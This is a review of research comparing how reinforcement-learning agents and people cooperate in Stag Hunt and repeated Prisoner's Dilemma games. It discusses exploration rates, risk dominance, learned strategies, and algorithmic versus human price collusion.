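Exploration helps a learner discover which action pays more, but it also makes the learner a less reliable partner. Suppose both learners rate Stag higher but act at random 30% of the time. Half of those random choices are Hare, so each one chooses Hare 15% of the time. In the game with g = −6, Stag is then worth

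0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 6 = 0.8,

which is less than the 1 that Hare guarantees. Two learners that start out choosing Stag will therefore learn to stop, and their estimates will be correct, given how the partner behaves.

More generally, a partner who rates Stag higher and explores at rate ε chooses Hare with probability ε/2. Stag remains the better choice only if ε/2 is smaller than the basin of Stag, or

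ε < 2(1 − p*).

Geng and colleagues' equations for Q-learners give the same limit, which is 25% in this game. At an exploration rate of 10%, Stag is worth 1.6 to a learner whose partner rates it higher than Hare, so the pair has good reason to keep playing Stag.

Programmers usually start with a high exploration rate and lower it during training. But by the time it falls below 25%, both learners may already value Hare above Stag. Each then has a partner that chooses Stag only when exploring, so lowering the rate further makes Stag even less attractive.

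Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that a burst of exploration can have a permanent effect. They study a smoother kind of Q-learning, where the probability of choosing Stag depends on the size of its advantage, A, and on an exploration parameter, δ:

probability of Stag = 1 / (1 + e^(−A/δ)).

A learner with a small δ explores little and chooses the better action almost every time, while a large δ brings its choices close to 50–50. Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024) report in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* that Q-learners in coordination games reach the same resting point wherever they start if they explore enough, but that with little exploration there are several resting points, and the starting point determines which one they reach.

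Leonardos and Piliouras use a Stag Hunt with h = 3, c = 2, m = 1.5 and g = 0, so p* is 0.6. Two learners begin near joint Stag, and their exploration rises and then falls back to zero. At first, more exploration only leads them to make more mistakes. Past a critical level, no resting point near joint Stag remains, and both learners drop to choosing Stag less than half the time. If both explore equally, the formula gives a critical level of δ ≈ 0.36, at which each still chooses Stag about 82% of the time.

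The learners don't return to Stag when exploration ends. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the pair has no symmetric resting point between 50% Stag and the 60% threshold, so as the exploration rate δ shrinks, the learners follow the lower set of resting points down to joint Hare. Enough exploration by either learner causes this, whatever the other does.

Exploration can also help. In a two-player coordination game where both players prefer the same equilibrium, enough exploration leads them to the risk-dominant one. If that equilibrium also has the higher payoff, exploration can move a pair out of the worse equilibrium, where they would otherwise stay.

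### What DQN agents did

The clearest baseline rates come from Wang and colleagues, who trained pairs of DQN agents in 2021. They mainly studied gifting, where agents can give each other part of their reward, but they also ran every game without it. They ran each game 1,024 times with random starting networks and lowered the exploration rate from 30% to 1% over 20,000 steps.

| Game | p* | Exploration rate below which two agents that rate Stag higher should keep choosing it | Runs ending in joint Stag |
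|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (g = −2) | 0.75 | 50% | 25.4% |
| Medium risk (g = −6) | 0.875 | 25% | 8.6% |
| High risk (g = −10) | 0.917 | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Assurance | 0.333 | Any rate | 56.8% |

A rough calculation comes close to the low-risk figure. If each random network is equally likely to rate either action higher at the start, both agents will rate Stag higher in a quarter of pairs. Those pairs have reason to keep choosing Stag because exploration starts at 30%, well below the limit of 50%. When only one agent rates Stag higher, its partner chooses Hare 85% of the time, so Stag is worth 2.4 less than Hare to that agent. The partner faces an agent that chooses Stag 85% of the time, but would gain only 0.4 by switching to Stag. The first agent will therefore probably give up on Stag before its partner takes it up.

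In the medium-risk game, exploration starts above the 25% limit, so even pairs that begin with Stag have a reason to abandon it. If exploration shrinks by the same fraction at every step, it falls below that limit after about 1,100 steps. In the high-risk game, it takes about 3,500 steps to fall below the limit of 16.7%, so the agents have much longer to switch to Hare. This fits the drop from 8.6% to zero.

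The agents' memory probably adds to the problem. It holds 100,000 past steps, so the early steps, when the agents explored heavily, stay in it throughout the 20,000 steps over which exploration declines. An agent that trains on random samples from this memory will underestimate how reliable its partner has become.

The Assurance result needs more care because Hare isn't a safe action in that game. Each player gets 2 for joint Stag, 1 for joint Hare, and nothing if their choices differ. The payoff for Hare therefore depends on the partner, and the game doesn't meet the definition of a Stag Hunt used here, which requires c ≥ m. Joint Stag had the higher payoff and was also the less risky (risk-dominant) outcome, but 43% of runs still failed to reach it.

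Wang and colleagues also had agents play the medium-risk game for ten rounds in a row, with each agent able to see its partner's last action. None of the runs reached joint Stag, compared with 8.6% in the one-round version. People, by contrast, chose Stag more often when they knew they would keep the same partner. They could see in advance why losing a round might lead to higher rewards later, whereas a DQN agent has to learn this from experience. It will rarely get that experience while its partner is exploring or has already settled on Hare.

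Larger groups also reached universal Stag less often. In medium-risk games where every agent chose one action to play against all the others, the rate was 7.8% with three agents and 5.1% with four.

### Do other learning algorithms do better?

Some newer algorithms reach joint Stag reliably, at least in less risky games. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) tested several of them on a game with h = 5, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 0. Three, including the paper's own, reached joint Stag in all 30 runs, but the others did not reach it consistently.

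The threshold in that game is exactly 0.5, so neither action is risk-dominant. Two policy-gradient learners starting at 50–50 would, on average, move toward neither action, and random starts should lead to each outcome equally often. A perfect record therefore shows that the learning rule can matter as well as the payoffs. But one of the three successful algorithms failed to repeat its success in another coordination game, and the paper suggests that this particular Stag Hunt may have suited it.

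*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also reports that two baseline algorithms reached joint Stag in a multi-step version of the game, whereas strongly risk-averse learners settled on Hare. These successes show that reinforcement learners don't always choose Hare. They don't contradict the DQN results, because the algorithms and games are different, and a threshold of 0.5 is much easier to meet than one of 0.875.

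### Rare mistakes and the very long run

Economists had a theory about why learning favours the risk-dominant outcome long before DQNs existed. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published one version in 1993, and Peyton Young published a related one the same year. The basic idea is to count how many mistakes it takes to move a population from one equilibrium to the other.

Suppose 100 players usually choose the better action given what the population did last time, but each has a small chance of making a mistake. With the payoffs of the medium-risk game, Stag is the better choice only if more than 87.5% of the population chooses it. It therefore takes about 88 mistakes to make Stag the better choice when everyone is choosing Hare, but only 13 to make Hare the better choice when everyone is choosing Stag.

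When mistakes are rare, 88 simultaneous mistakes are far less likely than 13, so in the long run the population spends nearly all its time at joint Hare, wherever it started. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population continues to spend a positive share of its time there as the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero. In a two-action coordination game like this one, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, even if the other equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff.

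A single Q-learner shows a similar imbalance. Suppose it has α = 0.1 in the medium-risk game, with estimates of 2 for Stag and 1 for Hare. If its partner chooses Hare by mistake twice in a row, its estimate for Stag falls from 2 to 1.2 and then to 0.48, which is below Hare. If many lone attempts had pushed its estimate for Stag down to −6, it would need 20 successful joint hunts, with no failures in between, to raise that estimate above 1. While both learners rate Hare higher, a joint hunt happens only if both explore Stag in the same round.

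Other trial-and-error rules can also favour Hare. A learning automaton raises the probability of an action according to the payoff it just produced, without storing an estimate of the action's value. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) explains that learners of this kind that occasionally choose at random may both end up choosing Hare in a Stag Hunt. The reason is again how much one player loses when the other departs from an equilibrium.

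### Where the long-run theory does not apply

The theory describes behavior after many moves between equilibria, which can take far longer than any training run. If each player in the population of 100 has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each period, 13 or more will err in the same period only about once every 30 billion periods. A population that starts at joint Stag would therefore stay there longer than anyone is likely to observe it, even though joint Hare is the stochastically stable outcome.

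Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the classic results concern large populations in which mistakes are rare, although the same tendency appears in many other learning processes. Two DQN agents differ from such a population in both respects. They explore heavily at first, and then so little that they may never leave the equilibrium they reach. Where they settle therefore depends mainly on the early drift and on their starting estimates.

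What learners settle on also depends on the kind of mistake they make. Geng and colleagues studied Q-learners that update their estimates using the average over a batch of rounds. A small batch gives a noisy average, so a few lucky joint hunts can make Stag look better than it is. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, but the expected time before a learner leaves an equilibrium grows exponentially with batch size, so doubling the batch roughly squares that time.

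They tested this in a Stag Hunt with h = 4, c = 2, m = 1 and g = 0, starting every learner at Hare. The threshold is one third, so Stag is risk-dominant. Learners with small batches soon moved to Stag, while those with large batches stayed at Hare. With exploration at 10%, a partner that rates Hare higher chooses Stag 5% of the time, so Stag yields 0.2 on average and Hare yields 1.05. Large-batch learners estimated these values accurately, which kept them in the worse equilibrium. Small batches made the estimates noisier, which allowed learners to leave it.

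The experiment shows that noise can move learners away from Hare when Stag is risk-dominant. When Hare is risk-dominant, noise might also move them away from joint Stag. Geng and colleagues determine which equilibrium prevails over a very long run by comparing how far the estimates must move to reverse their order with how much they fluctuate. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a repeated dilemma.

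For large batches and very rare exploration, Geng and colleagues' comparison favours Stag when

(h − c)(h − g) > (m − g)|c − m|,

provided that c and m differ. This is close to risk dominance, which compares h − c with m − g, but it isn't the same. If Stag is risk-dominant, the condition always holds. It can also hold when Hare is risk-dominant. With h = 4, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 0, the threshold is two thirds, so Hare is risk-dominant. But the left side of the inequality is 4 and the right side is 2, so the learners should spend more time at Stag.

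The difference arises because the learner's estimates are noisier at joint Hare than at joint Stag. At joint Hare, the learner rarely tries Stag, and the few payoffs it gets from Stag range from g to h. Its estimate for Stag is therefore very noisy and can occasionally rise above its estimate for Hare. At joint Stag, the learner rarely tries Hare, but the payoffs from Hare range only from m to c. Its estimate for Hare therefore fluctuates less, and it is less likely to switch by accident.

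This calculation treats the partner as a copy of the learner, so both switch to Stag at the same moment. Two separate learners find it harder to leave Hare, because the first one to switch gets the worst payoff until the other follows. The formula is good evidence that risk dominance isn't a universal law of learning, but it doesn't show that ordinary pairs of Q-learners will reach Stag in a reasonable time.

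### When agents never discover joint Stag

In the one-round game, two learners choosing at random both pick Stag a quarter of the time, so they quickly learn the payoff for cooperating. In games with many steps, Stag may require a long sequence of coordinated moves. Agents can then fail to cooperate because they have almost never experienced cooperation, which is a separate problem from the risk of choosing Stag when the other agent does not.

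Peysakhovich and Lerer built a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. An agent earned 1 point for moving onto a plant and lost points for moving onto the stag alone. If both agents moved onto the stag at the same time, each earned 5 points. In the main version, the stag moved towards the nearest agent. In another version, the stag ran away, and the agents never learned to hunt it because random movement rarely brought both of them onto it at once.

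A simplified calculation, in which the stag stands still and each agent is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, shows how severe the problem can be. When one agent steps on the stag, the chance that the other is there too is only 4%. The average reward from the 5-point prize is then 0.2 points, so with a penalty of just 0.21 points for stepping on the stag alone, an agent that steps on it loses points on average. Two agents who knew how to hunt together could still gain from hunting under a much larger penalty.

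Learning to cooperate can become harder even when the payoffs at the two equilibria stay the same. In another of Peysakhovich and Lerer's games, agents could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. Changing how long plants stayed young didn't affect what agents earned by always picking young plants or always waiting, but it changed how often a randomly moving agent came across a mature plant, and therefore how easily it could learn that waiting was worthwhile.

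Cooperation is easier to discover when agents can build it up gradually. In a third game, two agents earned a point each time they stepped together onto a marked square, after which a neighbouring square lit up. If one agent broke the streak, the other received a penalty that grew with the streak's length. A pair could learn to cooperate for one step, then two, and so on. Average payoffs changed smoothly as the risk increased, whereas pairs in the grid Stag Hunt tended either to hunt all the time or not at all.

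Shcherbinin and colleagues found a similar obstacle in Overcooked, a cooking game often used to test cooperation. In the layout they used, neither agent can complete a dish without the other. They trained agents with five learning methods, 25 times each, and the median final reward was zero for every method. One run reached 117, so it was possible to learn the task. These agents had no safe alternative like Hare, so avoiding risk cannot explain why most of them failed. Similarly, in Stag Hunts with many steps, a low rate of Stag is weak evidence about how learners respond to risk unless they have experienced joint Stag often enough to learn its reward.

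## Do people cooperate more than Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma?

The most detailed comparison of people and reinforcement learners uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which can become a Stag Hunt when players expect to meet again. Kasberger and colleagues measured how often people and Q-learners cooperated in twelve versions of the game, ranging from those where cooperating is too risky to be worthwhile to those where it is almost safe. People cooperated more than these Q-learners in all twelve, but Q-learners that explored more cooperated more than people in the easiest games. In a related price-setting experiment, pairs of learners cooperated better than pairs of people.

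### How repetition creates a Stag Hunt

In each round, two players who cooperate earn R points each, and two who defect earn 25 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. After every round, the same two players play another with a fixed probability.

As in Skyrms's example, suppose that each player either always defects or follows the trigger strategy, usually called grim trigger, which stops cooperating for good once somebody defects. If the chance of another round is 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average. With R = 32, a player can expect these totals:

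| | Partner: grim trigger | Partner: always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 4 × 32 = 128 | 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 |
| Always defect | 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 | 4 × 25 = 100 |

This is a Stag Hunt, with grim trigger as Stag and constant defection as Hare. The forgone gain is 128 − 125 = 3 and the possible loss is 100 − 87 = 13, so p* = 13/16, or about 0.81. Raising R to 40 changes only the top-left total, to 160. The forgone gain is then 35, and p* falls to 13/48, or about 0.27.

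The possible loss is always 13 because a constant defector can fool grim trigger only once. The forgone gain grows with the length of the match. If L is the average number of rounds, the threshold is

p* = 13 / ((R − 25)L − 12).

With R = 32 and an average of only two rounds, two grim triggers would earn 64 each, while a defector could earn 75 against one of them. The formula therefore gives a number above 1, which means that no level of trust would justify cooperating and this version isn't a Stag Hunt.

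### Twelve games, played by people and by learners

Kasberger and colleagues combined three values of R (32, 40 and 48) with four chances of another round (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95). Their Q-learners remembered only the previous round. Each learner therefore distinguished four situations, depending on who had cooperated, and estimated the value of each of the two actions in each situation. It weighted future rewards by the chance of another round.

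The learners began by acting almost entirely at random, and their exploration rate fell to 1% after about 9,000 rounds. Each pair trained together until neither learner had changed its preferred action in any situation for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. The two then played 1,000 more rounds without learning or exploring, and only these rounds counted toward the results. The experimenters trained 1,000 pairs for each game.

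The data for the four most favourable games came from new experiments with 240 people recruited in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Participants played up to 15 matches, keeping the same partner throughout each match and then switching to another from a group of ten. The data for the other eight games came from earlier laboratory experiments with the same basic design.

| Chance of another round | R | p* | People cooperating | Q-learners cooperating | Q-learners that explored more |
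|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | None | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
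| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

With the standard amount of exploration, the difference was statistically significant in eight of the twelve games. The other four all had a 0.9 or 0.95 chance of another round, and one of them had a gap of 41 percentage points. This large gap probably missed significance because most pairs of learners in that game cooperated either nearly always or hardly ever, and there were only six groups of people to compare them with.

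The gap was widest, at 59 points, in the game with R = 40 and a 0.75 chance of another round. This is surprising if risk alone explains the gap, because p* is only 0.27 in that game and grim trigger is risk-dominant. The DQN agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments failed mostly in games with thresholds of 0.75 or higher.

A likely reason is that the learners have to discover grim trigger, or something like it, before they can choose it. Early in training, each learner's partner acts almost at random. Cooperating then earns (40 + 12)/2 = 26 points on average and defecting earns (50 + 25)/2 = 37.5, and neither choice affects what the partner does next, so both learners are right to start defecting in every situation. Cooperating earns more only against a partner who responds to it, which neither learner has at that stage.

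In the four games that Kasberger and colleagues ran in the laboratory, people cooperated in 68% to 73% of rounds in their first match. The researchers point out that people have been learning to cooperate all their lives and can guess at a partner's intentions, whereas the algorithms start from scratch.

### When learners overtake people

The last column of the table shows results for learners whose exploration declined about 50 times more slowly. The extra exploration made cooperation rarer in most of the games where cooperation had been rare or moderate, but more common in the three most favourable ones. In the two games with a 0.95 chance of another round and R of at least 40, these learners cooperated slightly more than people, and the differences were statistically significant.

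That comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because their averages include the matches in which they were still learning. By their last match, people cooperated 93% of the time in both games, compared with 85% and 91% for the trained learners. But exploratory learners that remembered two rounds instead of one reached 97% and 100%. So some Q-learners cooperate more than experienced people when cooperation carries very little risk.

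Kasberger and colleagues tried 75 combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory. No combination produced the same result in all twelve games, but averaged over the games, people's cooperation rate was 20 to 50 percentage points higher than the learners' under every combination.

Different starting estimates didn't close the gap either. When the learners began with the most optimistic estimates possible, cooperation in the game with R = 40 and a 0.95 chance of another round rose from 55% to 71%. With the same R but a 0.75 chance, it stayed below 1%. Optimistic estimates evidently help when the incentives are good, but they don't make up for a partner who starts by acting at random.

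### The strategies each side used

Grim trigger makes risk easy to calculate, but players can also cooperate using more forgiving strategies. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. Win-stay-lose-shift also starts by cooperating, then cooperates only if both players took the same action in the previous round.

The strategies differ in what happens after one of two cooperating partners defects by mistake. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two tit-for-tat players take turns indefinitely, one defecting while the other cooperates. Two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect for one round and then go back to cooperating.

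In the four games with R of at least 40 and at least a 0.9 chance of another round, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and close variants made up 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. Learners sometimes played tit-for-tat but almost never grim trigger. They often played win-stay-lose-shift, which people did not use. They also often played a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round.

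Two players who follow win-shift-lose-shift alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection, so they cooperate half the time. With R = 48, 56% of learners used this strategy when the chance of another round was 0.9, and 64% did when the chance was 0.95. This increase lowered the learners' cooperation rate from 66% to 60%.

The strategy can arise when two learners have been defecting in every situation. As they keep earning 25, their estimate for defecting after joint defection may fall below their estimate for cooperating. If both switch at about the same time, they earn 48, which reinforces the switch. Either one could then do better by defecting when the other cooperates, but with R = 48 this would gain only 2 points every two rounds, and the learners often stop exploring before they discover the gain.

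Win-stay-lose-shift is a riskier way to cooperate than grim trigger or tit-for-tat, the two strategies people use. Against a constant defector, those two lose 13 points once, while win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperating every second round and loses 13 points each time. It also punishes defection less, so a defector gives up less. In the game with R = 40 and a 0.75 chance of another round, replacing grim trigger with win-stay-lose-shift raises p* from 0.27 to 0.91. Learners don't choose between complete plans, so this figure doesn't directly predict their behaviour. But it suggests that, with the same payoffs, cooperation can be much riskier for a player who quickly resumes cooperating after a defection than for one who keeps punishing it.

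With R = 32, win-stay-lose-shift can't sustain cooperation between self-interested players. Defecting against a cooperator gains 18 points immediately, and the single round of punishment takes away only 7. The paper describes it as an equilibrium when R = 32 and the chance of another round is 0.95, but these payoffs rule that out. In that game, 92% of the more exploratory learners ended up always defecting, although p* for grim trigger is only 0.10.

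The learners' strategies also depend on whom they train with. In the main experiment, each learner kept the same partner throughout, whereas people changed partners between matches. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched learners within groups of ten, as in their laboratory sessions, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The learners still rarely learned tit-for-tat.

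Rematching made the learners less cooperative overall. Their cooperation rate stayed below 10% except in the two games with a 0.95 chance of another round and R of at least 40. The gap in cooperation between people and learners therefore isn't due to people having a harder matching scheme. Training also took longer in these groups because all ten learners had to reach stable behaviour, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of changing partners.

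### Do people and learners respond to the same incentives?

People and Q-learners can respond to payoffs in similar ways even if one group cooperates much more than the other. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, took human cooperation rates from 24 versions of the game, using the first round of each person's seventh match. For each version, he found the 100 sets of simulations with the most similar incentives and calculated how often their Q-learners had learned cooperative strategies. The correlation between these frequencies and the human cooperation rates was above 0.8.

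A correlation that high doesn't rule out a large gap. Across the twelve games in the table above, the cooperation rates of people and the standard Q-learners are correlated at about 0.87, yet people cooperated 29 percentage points more on average. We can't measure the gap directly from Schaefer's figures either, because his score for learners is not a cooperation rate. It counts pairs that alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection as cooperative, but excludes pairs in which both play grim trigger, since these never return to cooperation after a defection.

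His work does offer a clue about why learners need better incentives. He pictures the choice between grim trigger and constant defection as a landscape with two valleys. The threshold p* marks the top of the hill between them, and so determines how wide each valley is. Schaefer also takes into account how deep the valleys are. In his simulations, cooperation became common once the drop towards cooperation, divided by the drop towards defection, exceeded

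(L − 1) × a factor that rises with exploration,

where L is again the average number of rounds.

A factor of 1 gave a fairly good dividing line for people. For Q-learners, the factor ranged from about 0.3, when the learning rate and exploration rate were both 1%, to about 140, when both were 10%. It was above 1 for most settings, so the learners usually needed more favourable payoffs than people did to cooperate. These learners never stopped exploring, so none of them became a fully reliable partner.

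The valley measure is promising, but the human evidence for preferring it to p* is limited. The two measures gave different predictions for only one of the 24 human experiments. In that experiment, fewer than half the people cooperated, as Schaefer's measure predicted.

Human behaviour in these games can look a lot like reinforcement learning. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder) uses data from 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 participants. Average cooperation was 10.5% where no equilibrium supported it, 18.6% where an equilibrium did but grim trigger was not risk-dominant, and 53.6% where grim trigger was risk-dominant.

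They then built a model in which each simulated person learns only whether to open a match by cooperating. At first, the probability of opening this way depends on how favourable the game is. After each match, the person becomes more inclined to repeat their opening action, in proportion to the total payoff. From the second round on, everyone follows the same fixed rule: they are very likely to cooperate if both players cooperated in the last round, very likely to defect if both defected, and cooperate about a third of the time if their actions differed.

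With just six parameters, the model predicted cooperation in new sessions at least as well as more complicated machine learning methods. It shows that people could learn by reinforcement and still cooperate more than Q-learners, though it doesn't prove that people think this way. The simulated people cooperate more because they can already reciprocate and only have to learn whether to trust a new partner, which is close to the choice between Stag and Hare. A Q-learner also has to learn how to reciprocate, with a partner that can't do so yet either.

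The model also produces wide differences between similar groups, like those in the Stag Hunt experiments. In games with middling incentives, cooperation rates in the middle 90% of simulated sessions ranged from 0% to 79%, even after 10,000 matches. Kasberger and colleagues found the widest gap in a game with roughly middling incentives, so the human average for that game, which comes from six groups, may be imprecise.

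### Why learners do better at keeping prices high

Sellers who cooperate keep prices high at their customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers don't communicate. Werner (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared people and Q-learners in a market where sellers could collude in this way, and found that two Q-learners sustained higher prices than two people did.

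The market had 60 simulated customers, each of whom bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was at most 4. Sellers had no costs and chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. If they charged the same price, they split the customers equally. In a single round, the competitive equilibrium is a price of 1, while 4 maximises the sellers' joint profit. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.95.

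Werner trained algorithms with 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, each in 1,000 markets, and selected the combination that did best on a mix of profit and resistance to exploitation. Two algorithms with this combination kept the average price at 3.98, while pairs of people averaged between 2.4 and 2.8 in each of their three matches. Choosing the best algorithm doesn't explain the whole difference, since the average price across all 10,000 combinations was 3.51. The revised paper, Werner (2025), again finds that prices in two-firm markets tend to rise with the number of algorithms, though its summary says only that markets "can become more collusive".

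The result looks like the opposite of what Kasberger and colleagues found, but it comes from a game where cooperation carries very little risk. Suppose a seller chooses between always charging 1 and charging 4 until the other seller undercuts, then charging 1 for good. Over an average of 20 rounds, two cooperative sellers earn 2,400 each. A seller who always charges 1 earns 630 against a cooperative seller, who earns 570, and 600 against another who always charges 1. These totals give p* = 30/1,800, or about 0.02. If the uncooperative seller instead charges 3 in the first round, p* is still only about 0.05. The games in which exploratory learners overtook people had p* values of 0.03 and 0.05.

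The selected algorithm also explored for far longer. Its exploration rate would have taken about 460 million rounds to fall to 1%, compared with about 9,000 for the standard learners in the repeated dilemma. It had 216 estimates to learn instead of eight, but it still had far more rounds to learn each one. In the dilemma, extra exploration helped in easy games like this one.

People also did worse in the market than in the comparable dilemmas. They cooperated more than 80% of the time in the easiest of those, but their market prices were only about half to three-fifths of the way from the competitive price to the most profitable one. In the market, they had six prices to choose from instead of two actions, so they had to settle on which price to cooperate at, and they played only three matches. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each of these mattered.

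The algorithms' advantage shrank when there were three sellers. The selected algorithms averaged a price of 2.26, higher than people's average in their first two matches but no different from their average in the third. Across all 10,000 combinations, the algorithms averaged 1.57, lower than people's average in the third match.

The algorithms' strategy helps explain this. With two sellers, the selected algorithm learned a version of win-stay-lose-shift that responds to undercutting with one round at the competitive price. A seller who undercuts a price of 4 by charging 3 gains 60 in that round but loses 90 in the next, so undercutting is unprofitable. With three sellers, undercutting gains 100 and the punishment costs only 60. Werner found that algorithms often learned this strategy in two-firm markets but only occasionally in three-firm ones.

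## Does the same gap appear in the Stag Hunt itself?

People probably do choose Stag more often than reinforcement learners in some Stag Hunts, but the evidence is much more limited than for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. No published experiment seems to have had pairs of people and pairs of learners play the same Stag Hunt under the same conditions. The closest evidence comes from people who played against learning programs, and from separate experiments on people and DQN agents that used similar payoffs. Those separate experiments suggest that people choose Stag far more often than DQN agents when the risk is low, and about as often when it is high.

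### People playing against learning programs

In *Does it Pay to Know More in Games of Incomplete Information?* (Nikolaychuk, 2012), 124 people played three games against a computer program, for 50 rounds each. One was a Stag Hunt with h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = 0, so the basin of Stag was 0.5 and neither action was risk-dominant. In the basic version, the program was a simple reinforcement learner. Neither the person nor the program was given the payoff table, and the only feedback each received was its own payoff after each round.

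The programs tended to earn more than the people, and Nikolaychuk concludes that simple learning rules can do well when the structure of the game is unknown. But the difference in earnings implies that people tended to choose Stag more often than the programs they faced. In this Stag Hunt, two players earn the same when their choices match, and when they differ, the one who chose Hare earns 1 more. The program's lead in average payoff therefore equals the person's rate of choosing Stag minus the program's.

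In another version, people saw the payoff table but the program still did not. These people chose Stag more often, and the programs then did too. People earned about 0.15 more per round than in the basic version and the programs about 0.20 more, so people's lead in Stag choices widened by about 5 percentage points. A person who knows the payoffs has a good reason to choose Stag for a few rounds even while the program chooses Hare, because the program can then learn the payoff for both choosing Stag when it tries Stag itself.

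The basic version matches people and programs unusually well on payoffs, information and experience. However, each program's choices depended on the person it faced, so the experiment can't show how often two programs or two people would have reached joint Stag. The learning rule also came from economists' models of how people learn, so it may behave more like a person than a DQN does.

The "humans" in the more recent *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) are simulated players based on prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains and losses. In its one-round Stag Hunt, pairs of AI agents settled on Hare, while most pairings that included a simulated human reached Stag. These results are evidence about how prospect theory affects play, and they apply to people only as far as the theory describes them well.

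### People and DQN agents on one scale

The next table compares the DQN agents trained by Wang and colleagues with people who played games with the same or similar basins. The human figures come from the 16-game experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues and from the earlier one-game experiments they collected. The DQN column gives the share of runs that ended in joint Stag, while the human columns give the share of people who chose Stag.

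| Basin, DQN game | DQN runs ending in joint Stag | Basin, human game | People choosing Stag in round 1 | People choosing Stag later | Human experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0.0% | 0.091 | 40% | 9% (round 15) | 70 people, 16 games at once |
| 0.125 | 8.6% | 0.125 | 52% | 0% (round 8) | 40 people, one game |
| 0.125 | 8.6% | 0.143 | 51% | 21% (round 15) | 70 people, 16 games at once |
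| 0.25 | 25.4% | 0.25 | 60% | 56% (round 8) | 110 people, one game, equivalent payoffs |
| 0.25 | 25.4% | 0.25 | 47% | 20% (round 8) | 40 people, one game |
| 0.25 | 25.4% | 0.25 | 50% | 0% (round 8) | 20 people, one game |
| 0.667 | 56.8% | 0.667 | 91% | 96% (round 8) | 96 people, one game, equivalent payoffs |
| 0.667 | 56.8% | 0.692 | 84% | 96% (round 15) | 70 people, 16 games at once |

The two rows marked "equivalent payoffs" are the best comparisons because people and DQN agents faced the same payoffs in these games, apart from the units and the zero point. Dal Bó and colleagues rescale every game so that the payoff is 0 for joint Hare and 1 for joint Stag. Each game can then be described by just the forgone gain and the possible loss. These are 1 and 3 in the DQN agents' low-risk game, and three of the earlier human experiments included games with the same values. In the Assurance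 game they are 2 and 1, the same as in a game that Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2012) tested on 96 people.

In the Assurance game, 96% of people chose Stag in round 8, whereas only 57% of DQN runs reached joint Stag. In the low-risk Stag Hunt, the figures were 56% and 25%. In the riskier games, about half the people chose Stag at first, but most of them soon stopped. With a basin of 0.125, none of the 40 people who played only that game chose Stag in round 8, so they ended slightly below the DQN agents.

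People's results also vary widely at the same basin. In the three sets of one-game experiments with a basin of 0.25, the share choosing Stag in round 8 was 56%, 20% and 0%. With a basin of 0.2, it ranged from 13% to 71%. The 13% figure comes from games in which Hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does, as it does in the DQN agents' Stag Hunts. Wang and colleagues didn't test a basin of 0.2, but their agents' results at 0.125 and 0.25 suggest that learners would have done about as well as the people in those games.

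People end up furthest ahead of the reinforcement learners in the Assurance game, where Stag is risk-dominant. The widest gap in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was also in a game where the cooperative strategy was risk-dominant. If people's main advantage were a greater willingness to take risks, we would expect the widest gaps in the riskiest games instead.

### What spoils the comparison

A DQN run counts as a success only if both agents choose Stag, while the human figures are for individual choices. In the low-risk game, 56% of people chose Stag in round 8. If pairing were random, both players would have chosen Stag in about 0.56 × 0.56 = 31% of pairs, only slightly more than the DQN agents' 25%. The true figure is probably higher, because people settled on Stag in some sessions and Hare in others, so those who chose Stag were more likely to meet each other. In the Assurance game, the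 same calculation gives 92% for people, which still leaves a large gap between them and the DQN agents.

The table also compares people's first choices with the learners' final ones. In the riskier games, 40% to 60% of people's first-round choices were Stag. That is well above the rate for trained learners, but about the same as for untrained DQN agents, roughly half of which would choose Stag. People started well above untrained agents only in the easier games.

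People had an advantage because they saw the payoff table before their first choice, so they knew that joint Stag was the best outcome without having tried it. The DQN agents had to discover the payoffs while their partners were also exploring.

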